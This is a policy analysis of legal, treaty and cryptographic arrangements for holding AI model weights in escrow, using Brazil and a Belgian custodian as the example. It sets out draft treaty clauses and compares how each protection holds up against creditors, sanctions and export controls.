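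Leicht, in *import imperatives*, recommends long-term agreements with developers, backed by governments and tied to data centre projects, but accepts that no agreement can fully rule out a cutoff. As a fallback, Leicht suggests that European allies jointly maintain a second-tier developer such as France's Mistral. Andersson Lipcsey favours a partnership of countries that would build its own models and guarantee its members access to them. The partnership would protect members from an outside government that controls the developer, but not from one another.

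Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that the host government of a leading AI company pledge not to nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes, ideally through laws and treaties. The government could still stop the company from selling a product. The pledge has much the same gap as central bank immunity because it protects the owners' property but not a foreign customer's access.

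Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes using cryptography as well as law. Nine founding countries would each hold part of an encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two thirds of them agreed. This is meant to stop the United States, which would have 52% of the votes and half the data centres, from taking over the project.

In one version of Patell and Guest's escrow, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise of restraint, that country could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement depends on the host being able to interfere, whereas a weight escrow works only if the host can't.

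We have to use the rules on reserves and international organisations to infer how legal protection for escrowed weights would work. The comparison of shields below, the table and the draft clauses all rely on that inference, and a court might see any of them differently.

### What the beneficiary owns before release

Immunity laws protect a foreign state's property, but Brazil may not own anything in the escrow before the weights are released. Until then, the developer owns the rights in the weights, the custodian probably owns the drive that holds them, and Brazil has only a promise of release.

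American law protects a central bank's cash deposit even though the deposit is only a claim on a custodian, so a promise can count as property. But Brazil has a claim to the escrowed weights only if the developer cut off access without good reason, and the developer may deny that it did.

Even if a court accepted that the promise was Brazil's property, immunity would protect it mainly from Brazil's own creditors. A bondholder, for example, could not take over Brazil's right to the copy. But a creditor of the developer has no claim against Brazil and wants the file itself. When investors pursued Kazakhstan's cash in London, the judge asked to whom the custodian owed the money. The equivalent question here is who owns the file, and the developer still does.

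Sanctions law sets a lower bar for what counts as property, because it can reach contingent interests. A ministry might therefore be able to block Brazil's interest in the escrowed weights even if a court would not recognize that interest as property it could protect.

The developer can avoid this problem by transferring a copy to Brazil at the start, or the host state can avoid it by passing a law that protects the escrow regardless of who owns the copy.

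### Contracts, trusts and a custodian's bankruptcy

An escrow contract binds the developer, the custodian and Brazil. If the custodian has no legal reason for refusing to release the copy, Brazil can sue. But the contract does not bind the developer's creditors, who never signed it, or any other government.

An escrow agreement can still set out what should happen if the law prevents a release. It might require the custodian to tell Brazil within a day, challenge the order in court, and keep the copy safe until the order ends. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend terms on notice and transition where customers can get them. They also point out that if a government ends access to a hosted model, the customer usually has no contractual remedy. A government may also block compensation, as the EU did when it barred Russian claims over contracts that its freeze had disrupted.

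In countries whose law recognises trusts, the custodian could instead hold the copy as a trustee for Brazil. A trustee's own creditors normally can't take trust property. The developer's creditors would also have trouble taking it, unless the developer set up the trust to cheat them. But somebody has to benefit from the copy until the release condition is met, and if that is the developer, its creditors can try to claim its interest. A trust is no better than a contract against a government, since a ministry can give orders to a trustee as easily as to any other custodian.

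Protection from the custodian's insolvency binds the custodian's creditors and the official who winds up its business. To get it, the custodian should keep the copy on separate equipment and record that it doesn't own the copy. If the custodian goes bankrupt, the copy should go to a new custodian or back to the developer, rather than to the highest bidder. The contract should name the successor and set aside money for the move, because a bankrupt company may stop paying for guards and electricity.

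A legal shield is worth having if the custodian is a private company, but it would not help if a solvent custodian is ordered not to release the copy.

### Giving the state its own copy

The developer could transfer ownership of a drive holding a copy of the weights to Brazil on the first day. The custodian would keep the drive locked, and a licence from the developer would let Brazil use the weights once the release condition was met. Owning the drive is safer than relying on ownership of the file, because legal systems differ on whether anyone can own data.

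The developer's creditors would then have a weak claim, because Brazil would own the drive. Brazil's creditors could try to seize it, but ordinary state immunity would give it some protection, though less if Brazil used it commercially. Using the model to defend government networks serves a public purpose, while renting it out to companies looks commercial.

Owning the drive that holds the weights would make Brazil more vulnerable to sanctions. A freeze of Brazil's assets would plainly cover the drive, whereas the custodian might argue that a conditional promise isn't yet an asset. Russia's central bank owned the bonds at Euroclear but still couldn't use them. Export controls depend mostly on what the technology is, where it is going and who will receive it, so owning the drive wouldn't remove the need for a licence.

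### A statute modelled on central bank immunity

A Belgian statute might make "a copy of model weights held under a registered escrow for a foreign state" immune from attachment and execution, before and after judgment, unless that state has expressly waived the immunity. Because the immunity would depend on registered escrow rather than ownership, it would cover the copy even while the developer owns it. Only the foreign state should be able to waive the immunity, because otherwise the developer could sign it away in a loan agreement.

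The statute should also say that the shield applies regardless of how the model is used. Judges disagreed about the question of use for central bank assets, and it would be even harder to answer for a model, because the same model can check tax returns and write advertisements within a minute.

A host state could pass this law for the same reason Congress acted in 1976, when it feared that foreign central banks would move their dollars elsewhere. The law would also harm creditors less than central bank immunity does. If a central bank's $2 billion is immune, its creditors can't collect from that money, but a developer that deposits a copy of its weights keeps the original, which its creditors can still pursue.

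The statute would bind only the courts. The Council of the European Union could still freeze the copy, and Belgian officials could still require a licence to export it. Belgium could add a ban on executive measures, as Spain has for the property of international organisations, but a Belgian statute can't override an EU regulation.

### A host agreement with inviolability

Belgium could instead promise Brazil in a treaty that no branch of its government will interfere with the copy. If the treaty also made the premises inviolable, officials could not enter them to take the drive.

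Inviolable premises would not be enough, because a ministry could stay outside and still order the custodian's staff in writing not to send the file. The treaty would have to protect the release of the weights as well as the drive that stores them. It would also need to grant a separate right to send the copy abroad, for the same reason that the international fuel bank in landlocked Kazakhstan needed a transport agreement with Russia.

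Belgium couldn't make these promises alone, because EU sanctions and export rules bind Belgian custodians directly. The EU would have to join the treaty or write an exemption into its rules. A host outside the EU, such as Switzerland, would have fewer governments to consult.

If the custodian were an international organisation, the treaty would normally give the protection to the organisation, which could waive it. Brazil would therefore need rights of its own.

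### Four events in Brussels

Suppose the developer has ended Brazil's access without good reason, and the custodian is about to send the file to Brazil's digital ministry. Consider four events, each happening on its own:

- A supplier with an unpaid €300 million judgment against the developer asks a Belgian court to attach the copy.
- The Council of the European Union puts the Brazilian ministry on a sanctions list.
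- The Belgian authorities tell the custodian that it needs a licence to send the file out of the EU.
- The US Commerce Department requires a licence to re-export the weights from Belgium to Brazil, and refuses to grant one.

| Shield | Creditor's attachment | EU blocking order | Belgian export licence | US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow contract or trust | A contract does not stop it, but a trust may | Release stops | Release waits for the licence | Custodian must refuse or risk US penalties |
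| Insolvency protection | Stops only the custodian's own creditors | Release stops | Release waits for the licence | Custodian must refuse or risk US penalties |
| Brazil owns the copy | Creditor probably fails | Release stops, and the freeze is easier to justify | Release waits for the licence | Custodian must refuse or risk US penalties |
| Statute modelled on central bank immunity | Creditor fails | Release stops | Release waits for the licence | Custodian must refuse or risk US penalties |
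| Host agreement that also binds the EU | Creditor fails | Release goes ahead if the agreement covers it | Release goes ahead if the agreement covers exports | Custodian must refuse or risk US penalties |

No shield changes the result in the last column, because the United States has promised nothing. A custodian with no American business could ignore the threat of penalties more easily, but it might have trouble buying chips or finding a bank.

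A creditor who loses in court can still do damage by delaying the release of the weights. Argentina's central bank waited years for American courts to confirm its immunity, and in that time a model could become obsolete. An immunity statute for weights should therefore require courts to rule within days.

Running the model in Brussels for Brazil might avoid the two licence requirements. The sanctions listing could still be a problem, because access to a powerful model might count as an economic resource.

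### Clauses that would close the gap

A treaty that dealt with all four events would need the host state, the beneficiary and the developer's home state as parties, as well as the EU if the host is a member. In plain words, it could say:

1. No court, legislature, ministry or other public authority of any party may seize, freeze, confiscate or otherwise interfere with the copy, its decryption keys or the equipment that holds it.
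2. This protection covers storing the copy, releasing it to the beneficiary, sending it abroad and running it for the beneficiary. It also covers the payments, electricity, computing power and repairs that these require.
3. This treaty is itself the licence for everything in clause 2, under each party's present and future export controls and sanctions.
4. A party that believes a release would cause grave danger must give the beneficiary and the custodian 30 days' notice, with reasons. In an emergency it may suspend the release at once, for up to 14 days.
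5. The beneficiary may take any dispute directly to an arbitral tribunal, which can order the release as well as compensation. An emergency suspension ends after 14 days unless the tribunal extends it.
6. The custodian may not waive these protections without the beneficiary's written consent.

Clause 1 borrows the idea of "interference" from the UN's privileges convention so that it covers freezes. Clause 2 avoids the weakness in Britain's agreement with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which protects deposits better than it protects their use. It also covers computing power, and running a model can take a lot of it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3's developer recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips.

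The standing licence in clause 3 has to be in a treaty or statute, because Commerce can't license an exception to a restriction it hasn't imposed yet. Congress might also have to pass a law before American agencies would honour the clause.

Clause 5 makes release the default, so a government that wants a longer suspension has to persuade the tribunal. Patell and Guest describe a similar default in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

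### Whether the home state would sign

The home state's signature would be the hardest to get. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the US administration was keeping the most powerful models from allies, even after it had lifted the June controls. By October the administration had a framework for overseeing AI models but had not published it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Until that is clear, an American developer may not know whether it can promise an escrowed copy.

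The United States might sign in return for something it wants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on the largest AI training runs and suggests offering access to AI infrastructure to countries that join. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) thinks most countries will reject binding rules on extreme AI risks unless access is part of the bargain. Stauffacher warns that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty made a similar bargain, and that many developing countries believe the nuclear powers never shared enough peaceful technology. Those countries may want a copy of the weights in escrow rather than another promise of access.

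The United States also has a commercial reason to sign. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. Washington stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. If allies don't trust American promises of AI access, they may also spend heavily on substitutes.

### Security exceptions, later laws and obedient custodians

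Governments will insist on a security exception, and they have a better case for one with model weights than with bank deposits. A government can later release money it froze by mistake, but a custodian that sends out the weights of a dangerous model may never get every copy back. The host government may also have good reason to stop a release to a country that has just invaded its neighbour. A treaty that left no way to block such releases would be a bad one, and few governments would sign it.

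The wording of the exception therefore matters more than whether there is one. "Grave danger" in clause 4 is meant to be at least as strict as the "necessary" test in the American treaty with Iran, and much stricter than the "appropriate safeguards" in Britain's agreement with the BIS. A tribunal rather than the government would decide whether the danger is real. Some governments would refuse to let outsiders judge their security. A realistic compromise for them might keep the notice and time limit but let the tribunal award only compensation.

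A legislature can also break the promise later, as Congress did with the treaty with Iran. The parties could choose a host whose constitution ranks treaties above statutes, but that would not bind the home state. Compensation from an international tribunal would be a poor substitute for the weights if only a few companies make comparable models and none of them will sell to Brazil.

The custodian may also obey an order that doesn't legally bind it, much as the BIS suspended Russia's central bank before Switzerland imposed its ban. A custodian that depends on American banks, chips or software has good reason to avoid a dispute with the US government. The contract can impose a large penalty for a wrongful refusal, but the custodian may prefer to pay it. This risk is a strong reason not to leave the decision to a single custodian.

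### Several copies and automatic release

The developer could deposit copies in several countries, so that an order in one would not stop the others. Bostrom suggests spreading an AI company's data centres for a similar reason. How much this helps depends on how independently the hosts act. Suppose each of three hosts has a 20% chance of blocking the release. The chance that all three block it is 0.8% if they decide independently, but 20% if they always act together. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom announced their bans on Russia's central bank on the same day, so three close allies would offer much less protection than three independent hosts. An American licence requirement could also cover every copy.

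More copies also give thieves more targets. If each site has an independent 5% chance of having its copy stolen, three sites raise the chance of at least one theft to about 14%. But spreading the copies protects them from events that no legal shield would stop. According to Stauffacher, attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

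Splitting the decryption key reduces the risk of theft. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026), which deals with confidential records rather than AI, explains that a sole custodian can alter, suppress or leak what it holds, and describes threshold decryption, which divides the power to decrypt among several trustees. For weights, the developer could encrypt each copy and split the key among five trustees, each in a different country, so that any three could rebuild it. The release could go ahead even if two governments forbade their trustees to cooperate, and a thief who stole one copy and two shares of the key still couldn't read the weights.

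The threshold should depend on what the parties fear most. Forethought wants six of the nine founding members to agree before anyone can decrypt the model, which makes it hard for one country to take it for itself. But any four members could then block a release. An escrow meant to guarantee access needs a lower threshold, though this weakens its protection against collusion.

Brazil could also keep the encrypted file itself, with only the key in escrow. The large export would then happen at the start, while relations were good, and the custodian would later have to send only a short string of characters. This would make a release faster and harder to intercept, but a ministry could still make it illegal by forbidding the custodian to send the key, as it could with the file.

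The parties could take the custodian out of the decision by building the release condition into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding tamper-proof security systems to AI chips, which could, among other uses, encrypt weights so that only specified devices could decrypt them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which weights stay unusable until an oversight body supplies a key. Both would help keep weights from unauthorized users. But whoever controls the key or the chip's rules can also refuse a release, so these systems could leave Brazil as dependent as before.

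A device in Brazil could instead unlock the model automatically if the developer stopped sending a regular signal that access was continuing. No ministry could then prevent the release by giving orders to a custodian. But Brazil, or a thief who had taken the device, could block the signal and unlock the model while the developer was still providing access. Patell and Guest, discussing automatic locks on weapons, observe that jamming a signal may be easier than forging one. The hardware may also be years away, and the home state would have to approve an export it could never take back.

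Even a perfect release would give Brazil only the version the developer had deposited. The home state could let Brazil keep that copy but forbid the developer to deposit the next one, unless the treaty also covered future models. An escrow therefore needs a schedule for updates, and a missed update should count as a reason for release. Otherwise Brazil's copy would fall behind its rivals' models. It would still be useful for routine work, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that an older model is "a floor, not parity" for cyber defence.
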